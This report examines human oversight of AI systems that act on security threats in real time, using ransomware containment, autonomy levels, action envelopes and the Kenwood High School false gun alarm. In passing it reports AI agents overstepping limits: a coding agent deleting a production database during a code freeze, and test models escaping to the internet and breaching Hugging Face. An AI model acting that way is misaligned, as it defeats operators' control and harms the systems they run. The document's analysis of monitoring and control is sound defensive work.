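# Human oversight of AI systems that make security decisions in real time

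## What counts as a real-time AI security decision, and what overseeing it means

An AI system makes a real-time security decision when it responds to a suspected threat within seconds or minutes, usually before a person has fully reviewed the case. It might flag suspicious activity, disconnect a computer, lock an account, block a payment or raise a weapons alarm. Human oversight means supervising and correcting these systems and taking responsibility for what they do.

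Suppose that at 2:14 on a Sunday morning a program on a company's file server starts renaming about 300 documents a second, giving each the same unfamiliar file extension. Ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key, leaves this kind of trace. A defence agent, security software running on the server, computes a score from the renaming rate, the program's name, the account it runs under and its deletion of backup copies. The score passes a threshold, so the agent classes the activity as ransomware. Four seconds after the first rename, it cuts all the server's network connections except the one to the security team's console. It alerts the analyst on duty and opens a ticket for the server's administrator. The forty people who use the server get no message, only an error when they next try to open a file. The analyst reads the alert six minutes later.

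The administrator's script could have produced nearly the same inputs while tidying an archive over the weekend and deleting old backups to make room, and the agent would have cut the server off just as fast.

Other fields run systems of the same type:

| Field | What goes in | What the system does at once | What a wrong action costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber containment | Activity on computers and networks | Isolates a machine or ends a login session | Staff lose a server until someone reconnects it |
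| Accounts and payments | Device, location, amount, payee | Locks the account or holds the payment | A customer cannot pay the rent |
| Weapons and baggage screening | Camera images, X-ray scans | Raises an alarm or diverts a bag | A search, a missed flight, or armed police facing an unarmed person |
| Monitoring of AI agents | The commands and written reasoning of an AI agent at work | Blocks a command or pauses the agent | Work stops, perhaps halfway through a change |

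The fields differ most in how much a person can undo afterwards. A bank can release a blocked payment within the hour, but nobody can undo police holding a student at gunpoint.

### Why the machine acts first

The usual reason is the attackers' speed. Security companies measure it by breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to a second machine. CrowdStrike (2026), a company that sells cyber defence and investigates break-ins, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The average was 1 hour 58 minutes when the company introduced the measure in 2018, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), a Russian-language news report on automated attacks. Under an older rule of thumb, defenders had one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to deal with it, but sixty minutes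 is about twice the 2025 average breakout time.

Attackers who use AI agents move faster still. CrowdStrike estimates that such an agent can issue about 1,500 commands an hour, or one every 2.4 seconds, while a person can issue a few dozen an hour. In a 2026 campaign against medical organisations in Argentina, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords) from the server that controls network logins.

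CrowdStrike has a stake in these numbers because they support the case for buying its products. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no products to sell, sees the same trend. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with gains in speed, scale and persistence. The agency also said the attackers were using old weaknesses, so some of the pressure for split-second defence comes from failures to fix them.

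Detecting an attack often takes less time than responding to it. In September 2026 intruders got into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure and used AI agents to continue the attack. The institute's team detected the intrusion in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to prepare a first response and needed nine more hours to contain the attack. Software authorized to cut the system off upon detection could have saved more than a day.

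Monitoring systems at large companies can also take in more events than any staff could read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioners' reports of tens to hundreds of billions of events a day at such companies.

Access controls can reduce the need for a fast response. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes an incident from Microsoft's files in which an AI agent went from searching public code for exposed credentials to extracting secrets from a cloud service in five minutes. A security team could meet a five-minute response target and still lose the data. The essay proposes refusing unauthorised requests where the data is stored, before anyone has identified a threat. Good access rules would reduce the number of decisions left to the detector, but they would do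 little for the file server if the ransomware runs under an account with full rights to rename files. That situation is common. CrowdStrike classed 82 percent of its 2025 detections as free of malware, with intruders increasingly logging in through valid accounts.

The staff who watch for attacks and respond to them work in a security operations centre, or SOC. For *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 practitioners on behalf of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. He found that 79 percent use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 percent have made them a defined part of the centre's operations. A separate SANS survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), found that 39 percent use AI for automated incident response, which could mean anything from drafting a ticket to isolating a server. Among those who use AI at all, 7 percent call their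 deployment fully autonomous.

In Bromiley's survey, 37 percent of respondents had confidence in AI decisions without human involvement for incident response, but only 30 percent did for confirming that a threat is real. Oddly, some practitioners apparently trust AI to respond to a threat but not to confirm that it is real.

### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A detector can raise a false alarm by mistaking harmless activity for a threat, as with the administrator's script, or it can miss a real attack. Raising the score threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a better detector or better input.

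How many alarms are real depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all events that are real threats. For example, a network might have one million events a day, ten of them from real attacks, and a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless events.

- Of the ten attacks it catches 9.9 on average and misses 0.1, so one attack slips through every ten days.
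- Of the 999,990 harmless events it flags 0.1 percent, which makes about 1,000 false alarms a day.
- Of roughly 1,010 alarms a day, 9.9 are real. That is just under 1 percent.

In general, with base rate *r*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*). A higher detection rate hardly helps here, since 99 in 100 alarms would still be false even if the detector caught all ten attacks. To make half the alarms real, its builders would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000 harmless events.

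The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. In the example it is 0.1 percent, yet 99 percent of the alarms are false. A vendor can accurately advertise the 0.1 percent rate and leave a buyer unprepared for how many of the alarms will be false.

Ndichu and colleagues trace the argument to Stefan Axelsson, who described this base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection more than two decades ago. They also cite a recent measurement in one large operations centre, where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a true attack. That is about a hundred times worse than the worked example. The figure comes from a single site and other centres will differ, but it suggests that the example is not too pessimistic.

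At ten minutes each, 1,010 alarms a day take 168 hours to review, or 21 eight-hour shifts. A team with fewer analysts will leave some alarms unopened, and leaving a true alarm unopened has the same effect as failing to detect the attack. If the system acts on every alarm, it will take about a thousand wrongful actions a day. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a real attack may be a good reason to make someone log in again, but it is a poor reason to cut off a hospital's database.

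An automated system can reduce the share of its alarms that are false by acting only on events where the base rate of attacks is higher. Suppose that fifty servers a day rename files in bulk and that five of them are under attack. Harmless bulk renaming looks much like an attack, so assume the detector wrongly flags one in ten of the other 45 servers. It then raises about five true alarms and 4.5 false ones. About half the alarms are real, even though the detector's false-alarm rate is a hundred times higher than before. A claim that an automated action is safe therefore means little unless it specifies which events the system applies the action to.

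Many teams could not do this calculation for their own tools. Bromiley found that 25 percent track recall, the share of real threats the AI catches, and 17 percent track the false-positive rate, while 45 percent track time and cost saved.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts within set limits while a person supervises and can stop or reverse it. With a human out of the loop, as with most spam filters, nobody supervises the system as it acts, and people learn of its errors from logs or complaints. A system's action envelope is the written set of limits on which actions it may take, on which targets and under what conditions. An override is a human act that cancels, stops or reverses a decision.

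In the file server example, an agent with the analyst in the loop waits six minutes for approval while the ransomware renames 108,000 files. If the analyst is on the loop instead, the agent stops the ransomware after about 1,200 files, and the analyst then checks whether the agent was right and reconnects the server if it was wrong. Requiring approval first protects better against false alarms, while letting the agent act under supervision limits the damage from real attacks. This is one reason a company may let the same agent isolate laptops on its own but require approval before it acts on the server that controls logins. Engineers also use scales with more levels of autonomy.

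These labels describe how oversight is set up, but practice can drift from that over time. If the analyst stops opening the alerts, the human is no longer in the loop, even if the written policy still requires human review.

### What effective oversight requires

In the summer of 2025, researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computing seminars, to settle what human oversight of AI is. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define it as a human activity to monitor and intervene in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system is running, to mitigate risks sufficiently. By this definition, someone who watches but cannot intervene is not overseeing the system. Training staff and designing good screens do not count as oversight either, although oversight depends on both. Somebody has to decide how much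 risk may remain for mitigation to be sufficient, and the participants accepted that legal criteria alone cannot settle this.

In their account, whether oversight works depends on the person doing it meeting four conditions. A security team can meet any three of them and still lack the fourth.

The first is epistemic access, or knowing what matters in the situation. Suppose the analyst's alert reads "ransomware behaviour, score 97" but omits the name of the program and the administrator's note about weekend maintenance. The analyst has the authority to reconnect the server but no grounds for deciding whether to. This is a common complaint. Forty percent of Bromiley's respondents named transparency and trust in AI decisions as a challenge, more than named any other challenge.

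Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. A night-shift analyst who sees at once that the agent has isolated the wrong server lacks this power if only the day shift has the rights to reconnect it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives an example from outside security. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

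Self-control means that the person can settle on a course of action and carry it through. An analyst may know what to do and have the button to do it, but not press it after eleven hours of a night shift, or after seeing a colleague punished for reconnecting a machine that turned out to be infected. The EDPS's list has "agency" instead of self-control and stresses the fear of consequences. Its starkest example is one of inattention. The safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was watching a television show on her phone.

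The last requirement is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk that the role exists to reduce. An analyst paid by the attackers doesn't meet it, and neither does an honest one whose manager counts closed tickets. Crowley found that the number of incidents handled has been the most common SOC metric for ten years, with 70 percent of respondents reporting it. Such a metric gives an analyst a reason to close the file-server alert quickly, but not to close it correctly. The EDPS gives the example of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices. Staff had the formal power to reject a wrong notice, but management rewarded volume, and many staff passed the notices through without proper review.

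Langer and Sarah Sterz, who presented the underlying theory at the seminar, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible for the outcome and have fitting intentions. If they are right, appointing an overseer who lacks the knowledge or power to act doesn't protect a company, though it does give the company someone to blame.

### Single decisions and the system over time

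Nobody met the four conditions during the first four seconds on the file server, because no analyst knew of the renaming or could have acted on it in time. People can oversee what follows by checking the agent's action and reversing it if it was wrong. They can also oversee the agent itself by reviewing its behavior across thousands of such cases and changing its threshold, inputs or envelope.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, separates real-time oversight, which halts or overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, which works on aggregate data over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. It adds a compliance layer for enforcing legal and contractual duties. One person may work in more than one layer, as when an analyst reconnects a server and also reports that the agent keeps mistaking maintenance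 scripts for attacks.

Reviewing decisions one at a time cannot replace the systemic work, because a missed attack produces no alert to review. If the detection rate on the network with a million events a day slips from 99 to 90 percent as attackers change their methods, missed attacks rise from one every ten days to one every day. The analysts' queue, however, shrinks only from about 1,010 alarms to about 1,009. An analyst who judged every alarm correctly would still have no way of noticing the lower detection rate.

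Aggregate figures have the opposite weakness, because they don't show individual mistakes. A monthly chart may show that the agent isolates the right machine 98 times in 100, and a company may be right to keep it running. But if one of the two mistakes isolates a payroll server on the morning salaries are due, the only oversight that helps the payroll office is a person who can see the mistake and reconnect the server.

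## Deciding what the system may do without asking

A person could not have approved the file server's isolation in time, but could have decided the week before to let the agent isolate that kind of server on that kind of evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes this as moving the human decision upstream. An accountable person sets the action envelope, which is the range of actions the machine may take without asking. The machine acts at full speed inside it, and people audit a sample of its actions afterwards. Actions outside the envelope wait for approval, and any that cannot wait are prohibited.

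The system may act without asking only when the action is urgent and the organisation can undo it before the damage becomes intolerable. Disconnecting a laptop for ten minutes usually meets the second condition, but wiping its disk does not, however urgent the case looks.

The limits also have to hold when the system does not follow instructions. Ghanem recounts a 2025 trial in which an AI coding agent deleted a live production database during a declared code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could not have deleted the data if it had lacked access to it. A snapshot saved the data. The vendor responded by automatically separating development data from production data, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

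### Five criteria and a ceiling

Ghanem uses five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Supplies information at most | Perform the action |
| L1, advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act |
| L2, approved | Prepares the action and executes it after approval | Approve each action |
| L3, bounded | Acts inside the envelope | Watch, veto or halt, and audit a sample |
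| L4, full | Acts | Learn of it afterwards, if at all |

L2 puts a human in the loop and L3 puts one on the loop. Ghanem thinks most disputes about human oversight are really disputes about which of these two people mean, and that the answer differs from action to action. Five properties of the action decide it:

- Consequence is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong.
- Reversibility is whether people can undo the action, and how fast. Ghanem gives it the most weight, because a mistake that people can undo is only a cost.
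- Time-criticality compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review the case. Suppose the company can bear to lose one minute's worth of files, about 18,000 at 300 a second, and a review takes ten minutes. The window is a tenth of what the reviewer needs, so approval in advance is not an option.
- Verifiability is whether a check exists that is independent of the model taking the action.
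- Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can shape the inputs, or whether the action touches the defence itself, such as its training data or alarm thresholds.

A team can measure whether an agent and the model that checks it fail independently. Suppose the agent is wrong in 5 percent of the cases where it proposes to act, and a second AI model checks each case first. In tests with planted errors, the second model misses 10 percent of them. If the two models fail independently, a wrong action passes the check in 0.5 percent of cases. But if both were trained on similar data, the checker will often misjudge the same scripts that the agent does. It might miss 30 percent of the agent's own errors, and a wrong action would then pass the check in 1.5 percent of cases.

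Ghanem calls the ratio of those two miss rates, here 30 to 10, the coincident-failure ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the agent and the checker fail independently. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the agent errs on case *x* and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses the error. The share of cases in which an error goes undetected is E[*b*]E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*), and the covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both. A fixed rule, such as looking up the server in the calendar of planned changes, does not share a model's systematic weaknesses, so Ghanem prefers such checks wherever they exist.

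The criteria then set the highest level an action may have:

- L4 requires a fast automatic undo, low consequence, a strong independent check and low exposure to attackers.
- L3 requires a decision window too short for human review, plus either easy reversal or a strong independent check. An action that misses just one of the L4 conditions also qualifies.
- L2 is for actions with high consequence or poor reversibility, where there is time for an informed review.
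- L1 is for actions with no good independent check and either high consequence or high exposure.
- People alone may change an envelope, accept leftover risk, disable a control or decide to retrain a model.

The accountable owner decides where "low" ends and "high" begins, and records the choice.

The rule can support two different levels for the same action. Isolating the file server is urgent and reversible, which allows L3, but it may also be high-consequence and rest on evidence that is hard to verify, which points to L1. Ghanem does not say which condition takes precedence. A cautious owner would choose the lower level, and an owner who has just lost a server to ransomware would probably choose the higher one. The L3 condition also accepts a strong check in place of reversibility, although Ghanem elsewhere treats reversibility as the defining property of anything inside the envelope.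 A company adopting the rule would do well to require reversibility in every case.

### The rule applied to four actions

**Ranking alerts.** Ghanem permits L4, because reordering a list changes nothing on the network, and asks for an audit of how the ranking drifts. L4 seems too permissive for a busy team. On the network with 1,010 alarms a day, three analysts who spend ten minutes on each alarm can open 144. The ranking determines which 866 go unread, and attackers can influence it through the activity that sets off the alarms. L3 seems a safer limit, with someone regularly opening a sample from the bottom of the list.

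**Blocking an address with automatic expiry** gets L3, provided the envelope limits both the duration and the number of blocks. For example, if each block lifts after 30 minutes and the agent may add no more than 25 in any half-hour, it can never have more than 25 addresses blocked at once. The owner can calculate this worst case without knowing how accurate the detector is. The cap still needs care, because thousands of people may share one address.

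**Isolating a production host.** A production host is a machine that real users depend on. Ghanem allows isolation at L3 if automatic restoration exists and the team has tested it, and at L2 otherwise. The agent may therefore isolate the file server at once if both conditions are met, but otherwise has to wait for the analyst.

**Retraining the detector.** An attacker who can slip examples into the new training data might teach the detector that mass encryption is normal at weekends, and that error would affect every later decision. The accountable owner must first decide whether to retrain. The retraining then proceeds at L2, with planted samples to reveal poisoned data, and an independent party tests the new model on data kept out of its training.

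One objection to the L2 ceiling for an untested server is that waiting for approval restores the delay the company bought the agent to remove. Ghanem largely agrees, and expects people to drop an approval step that holds up work that takes seconds.

Coding agents offer some evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this stops users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the requests, which the company takes as a sign that review can become a habit. The approval rate alone cannot show this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if the other 3 percent were unsafe. Evidence of careful review would have to show that users refuse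 the unsafe requests. Anthropic also found that its automatic mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. But the company has a product to promote, and a bad edit to a program usually does less harm than a hospital database going offline.

The objection is strong against requiring approval for every action, but much weaker against an envelope, because people then review only the actions outside it. If an agent proposes 200 actions a day and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes about 33 hours. If 190 fall inside the envelope, reviewing the other ten takes 100 minutes. Ghanem hypothesizes that at high volume, auditing a sample of bounded actions will catch more errors than approving each one, but says this still needs to be tested by experiment.

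A middle course for urgent cases is to let the agent take a milder action while it waits for approval. Suppose the agent may limit the server to three file changes a second but needs approval to disconnect it. If the cause is ransomware, it will have renamed about 2,300 files instead of 108,000 by the time the analyst opens the alert six minutes later. If the cause is the administrator's script, the script will run late, but the forty users will have stayed connected.

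### Writing the envelope as a set

A ceiling for "isolating a host" leaves open which hosts, at what times and holding what data. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, fill this in with an idea from self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. The authors define a similar domain for a security agent, with four dimensions: asset classes *A*, time windows *T*, levels of data sensitivity *D* and permitted responses *P*. The envelope is a subset of all their combinations:

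ODD ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

Four asset classes, three kinds of time window, three data levels and five responses make 180 combinations, and the owner permits some of them. The permission "The agent may isolate machines" is therefore incomplete, because it specifies only the response. It should also specify the asset class, data level and time window, as in "The agent may isolate a test machine holding internal data during normal operation."

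Kang and colleagues give this example for a company's security operations centre:

| Dimension | Inside the envelope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production machines, sandboxed accounts | Production access roles, customer-facing services |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal or low-sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
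| Response | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation, change policy across several |

A production file server would normally fall outside this envelope, but the framework has an extension rule that can admit more combinations. For example, a severe ransomware indicator, together with fresh proof that the software involved is genuine, may temporarily let the agent isolate a production machine. Without an exception like this, the agent could not take this step in the emergency it is there for. However, the exception depends partly on the ransomware indicator, which the administrator's script can set off, and proof that the software is genuine does not show whether it is doing something harmful.

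The agent's authority also depends on which of four control states it is in:

- In the advisory state, the agent proposes and a person decides.
- In the reversible automated state, it acts alone, provided that the team can roll the action back within a fixed time.
- In the high-impact automated state, it takes serious actions that someone has authorised in advance, and a person must review them afterwards. Freezing the account that a critical program runs under is one example.
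- In the halt state, the agent is out of action and keeps only a minimum of authority. This is the safe state.

Alarms, overrides and failed update checks can all move the agent from one state to another. The same agent might isolate a machine without asking on Tuesday but only give advice during Saturday's maintenance. The high-impact state is more permissive than Ghanem's rule, which would send most high-impact actions to a person whenever time allows. Kang and colleagues partly make up for this by requiring two people to approve high-impact actions on identities, customer-facing systems or policies that span organisations.

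### A migration mistaken for ransomware

Kang and colleagues describe a case much like the administrator's script. An agent in the reversible automated state sees mass file renaming on a critical application server. It isolates the server, ends the open sessions and freezes the account that the application uses. But the renaming was an approved bulk migration, and the isolation disrupts a service that customers rely on.

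The paper then audits the case on four points. The records are complete enough to reconstruct events, a qualified person could have overridden the agent in time, and the rollback works. The action fails only on the fourth point, the envelope, because the company had not encoded the migration window in it.

The agent's action counts as a violation only if the envelope lists what the agent may do and forbids everything else. Software that checks actions against a list of forbidden conditions would have found nothing wrong, since nobody had listed the migration. Even a well-written clause about migrations would have failed if the agent had no way to learn that one was under way. Kang and colleagues mainly blame the company for not connecting the agent to its records of planned changes. They also find gaps in the supplier's testing and in the delivery of logs.

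One proposed remedy is for the agent to drop to the advisory state whenever it lacks information about planned changes. That would have prevented this outage, but it also gives attackers a reason to cut off that information before they attack. A second is for the company to suspend the agent's authority to act alone after repeated false alarms on the same class of critical asset.

The remaining remedy is to require two independent signs of ransomware before the agent isolates a server. In the earlier example, bulk renaming alone produced about five true alarms and 4.5 false ones a day. If a second, independent sign appears in 90 percent of real attacks and 10 percent of harmless cases, an agent that requires both will isolate about 4.5 attacked servers a day and one harmless server every two days. But about one real attack every two days will have to wait for a person.

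Independent signs are hard to find. A second sign adds little evidence if it has the same cause as the first. The administrator's script, for example, deleted old backups for the same innocent reason that it renamed files, so deleted backups would be a weak second sign. A missing entry in the change calendar would be a better one because it comes from a different source.

In Kang and colleagues' other scenario, a company lets its agent revoke credentials across the whole organisation. After maintenance, the clocks drift apart and time-based login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack and locks out legitimate users everywhere. Kang and colleagues would remove that permission and leave the agent narrower responses, such as slowing logins or blocking particular sources. The same wrong diagnosis would then have done far less damage.

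Neither paper reports a test in a working operations centre. Kang and colleagues tested SecODD only on scenarios, and the passes in their audit follow from the scenarios' assumptions. Ghanem's paper reports no new experiment.

Evidence from related fields is limited too. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 systems that use language models to help keep online services running. Fourteen only gave advice or analysis, and six could investigate but not change anything. Two could change a service without asking, both within narrow limits. The evidence for one was a user study with 20 engineers and five incidents, and the evidence for the other was benchmark tests. Neither had a controlled comparison of outcomes in production.

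Zhao and colleagues found only one such comparison in the wider literature they reviewed. It came from Narya, an older system that predicts failures in cloud machines and takes preventive steps from a short list. Its record covers fifteen months, and they credit the narrow range of actions for the quality of the evidence. This is a good argument for starting with a small set of permitted actions, since a team can measure their effects. But machine failures do not adapt to the defence as attackers do, so the result may not apply to security.

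### Reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting

Another approach is to set autonomy by the type of action. The security team keeps an autonomy matrix with a row for each workflow and separate levels for reading data, writing changes, sending messages outside the team, spending money or computing quota, and deleting things. An agent that handles phishing might search mailboxes freely but need approval for every email it removes.

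An action is a write if the agent can restore the earlier state in the same system without a saved copy, and a deletion if it can't. Isolating a machine is a write, because the agent can reconnect it. Killing a suspicious process is a deletion, because it erases the contents of the process's memory, which may have been the best evidence of the attack. A backup can justify giving the agent more autonomy over a deletion, but the matrix still lists the action as a deletion. Backups can fail, and the owner should be able to see what the agent could destroy if one did.

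When an action falls into two classes, the stricter level applies. If the agent may isolate machines alone but needs approval to send messages, an isolation that automatically emails customers also needs approval. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page, so if an agent reads outside material, the team should require approval for actions that could cause serious damage or can't be undone, or limit those actions tightly.

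The matrix and Ghanem's rule require different evidence before an agent may isolate machines without approval. Ghanem wants a tested way to restore the machine. A team using the matrix would typically start by approving each isolation and tracking the agent's accuracy. After three months of accurate isolations, it might let the agent isolate up to five workstations per incident on high-confidence detections. The restoration test shows that people can repair a mistake, and the track record gives some idea of how often they will have to. A short record is weak evidence, because even after twenty isolations without an error, the true error rate could be nearly 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

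The matrix covers messages and spending, which are missing from SecODD's example. SecODD makes time a separate dimension, whereas a team using the matrix would have to remember to write a migration window into the limits. A usable permission for the file server needs elements of both. It would let the agent isolate one server per incident, except during planned changes, and require approval before the agent notifies customers.

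### What CISA and its partners recommend

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The Australian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), covers agents built on large language models in all kinds of work.

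The agencies advise organisations to use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. High-impact actions always need approval beforehand. The agencies suggest requiring approval for system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

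The agencies recommend that organisations choose safeguards by classifying actions according to impact, likelihood and reversibility. Unlike Ghanem, they do not include urgency. They also recommend that agents stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain. This is sound advice for an agent that handles invoices, but on the file server, stopping to ask gives ransomware more time. The owner therefore has to work out in advance whether acting or waiting is the safer default.

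The agencies suggest having several agents jointly approve an action when the stakes are moderate, and adding a person when they are high. Copies of one model could easily make the same mistake, so a team should measure the coincident-failure ratio before relying on joint approval.

Advice written for cyber defenders leaves more room for speed. In guidance of 27 May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) accepts that AI can run several response playbooks, which are prepared sequences of steps, at machine speed during simultaneous incidents. It recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are narrow, preapproved and reversible, but it also recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop, for example, is reversible but also changes the laptop's state. The two recommendations are consistent only if approval in advance, through an envelope,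 counts as human approval. The directorate probably intends this but does not say so, and a company would be wise to state it in its own policy.

An incident that summer showed why a capable agent needs more than written limits. OpenAI had switched off several models' usual safeguards to test their hacking ability. To find the solution to a benchmark, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its statement of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed that the test did not reflect normal conditions. It advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and extend autonomy only as their assurance matures. A security agent should not have access to the controls that enforce its envelope.

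### How envelopes widen unnoticed

Even carefully set permissions can expand without anyone deciding that they should. The joint guidance describes a fictional company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts to avoid friction, and checks those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent. When an attacker later takes over a minor tool in its workflow, they gain its power to alter contracts and approve payments.

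A related fault is the stale "allow" decision, in which the system checks a permission at start-up and keeps using the answer after circumstances have changed. The agencies recommend checking authorisation at every request, but that check relies on accurate labels. If a team starts running a customer-facing service on a machine still labelled as a test machine, the envelope covers a production system even though nobody has edited it, and the agent may isolate the machine without asking.

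Growing trust adds to the pressure to let a system act without asking. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom. Some of this trust may be justified, since users learn what the tool does well and the tool improves. The study covered individual programmers, but a security team that has seen a system make a hundred good isolation decisions will feel the same pressure.

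Ghanem proposes recording every expansion of what the agent may do without asking, along with the name of the person who approved it. Expiry dates and set triggers for review help to catch changes nobody recorded. Even with complete records, reviewers can still miss a gradual drift, because each step may look reasonable compared with the last. If the limit of five workstations per incident rises by 20 percent every quarter, then after two years the agent may isolate 21 without asking. Whoever approves the next increase should therefore compare the new limit with the original five and ask whether the evidence supports the whole change.

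## Who may intervene and who answers for the result

Written limits leave open who may overrule the system once it has acted and whether everyone else will treat the decision as final. In October 2025, officials in a Maryland school district overruled a false weapons alarm within two minutes, but armed police still came to the school.

### An alarm that officials had already cancelled

Omnilert sells software that searches images from a school's existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. Omnilert's staff check each flagged image and forward it if they think it may show a gun. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's safety department then validate or cancel the alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but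 only "for awareness purposes".

On Monday 20 October, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. The district gives this timeline:

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issued an alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06.** The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police official who works with the schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
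- **7:17.** The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after hours, so the officer called the local precinct.
- **7:23.** The first police officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Most of the detail about what happened next comes from a lawsuit the four students later filed, which Simpson (2026) summarises in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. The students say at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran toward them, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, which draws on body-camera footage, reports that officers detained all four but searched only one. The officers found no gun.

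Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported in November 2025, and The Baltimore Banner gives the fullest account of its findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The investigators found that zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation notice. The principal told them she saw the notice only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken with police, who told her that officers had already cleared the grounds.

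The district said it had trained principals in person before it switched the system on, but it had no attendance logs to prove this. The investigators found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. They found no bias in the software and said it had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part.

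UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips* adds, citing an Ars Technica article about the case, that the principal had received no Omnilert training and that her message to the school officer said the object "might not" be a weapon. If this second-hand account is right, her doubt was no longer part of the report when the first patrol car set off to find a person with a weapon.

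The students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups representing the students. The students allege unlawful stops and searches, inadequate procedures and negligence. They want damages and a court order barring the district from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has ruled on any of this.

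The right remedy depends on which account of the principal's actions is correct. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says that she overrode the cancellation and asks whether she had the authority to do so. The principal told the Inspector General that she did not know about the cancellation. A clearer rule about authority would help if the lawyer is right, but if the principal is right, she would have needed a better display or a call from a colleague.

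The district seems to have been unsure whom a principal should contact. Its spokesperson, quoted in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, first said the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school officer. By Thursday the spokesperson was saying administrators are expected to work directly with central security.

### What makes an override stick

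An override is binding only if everyone downstream receives it, knows it is final, and knows who may reopen the decision. Kenwood had trouble with all three.

Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation, and the complaint says much the same. But the principal's report reached the patrol cars through the school officer and the precinct, and the students allege that the responding officers had not seen the cancellation. Notifying the original recipients is not enough once one of them has passed the warning on. WMAR-2 News reports that the Inspector General found the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

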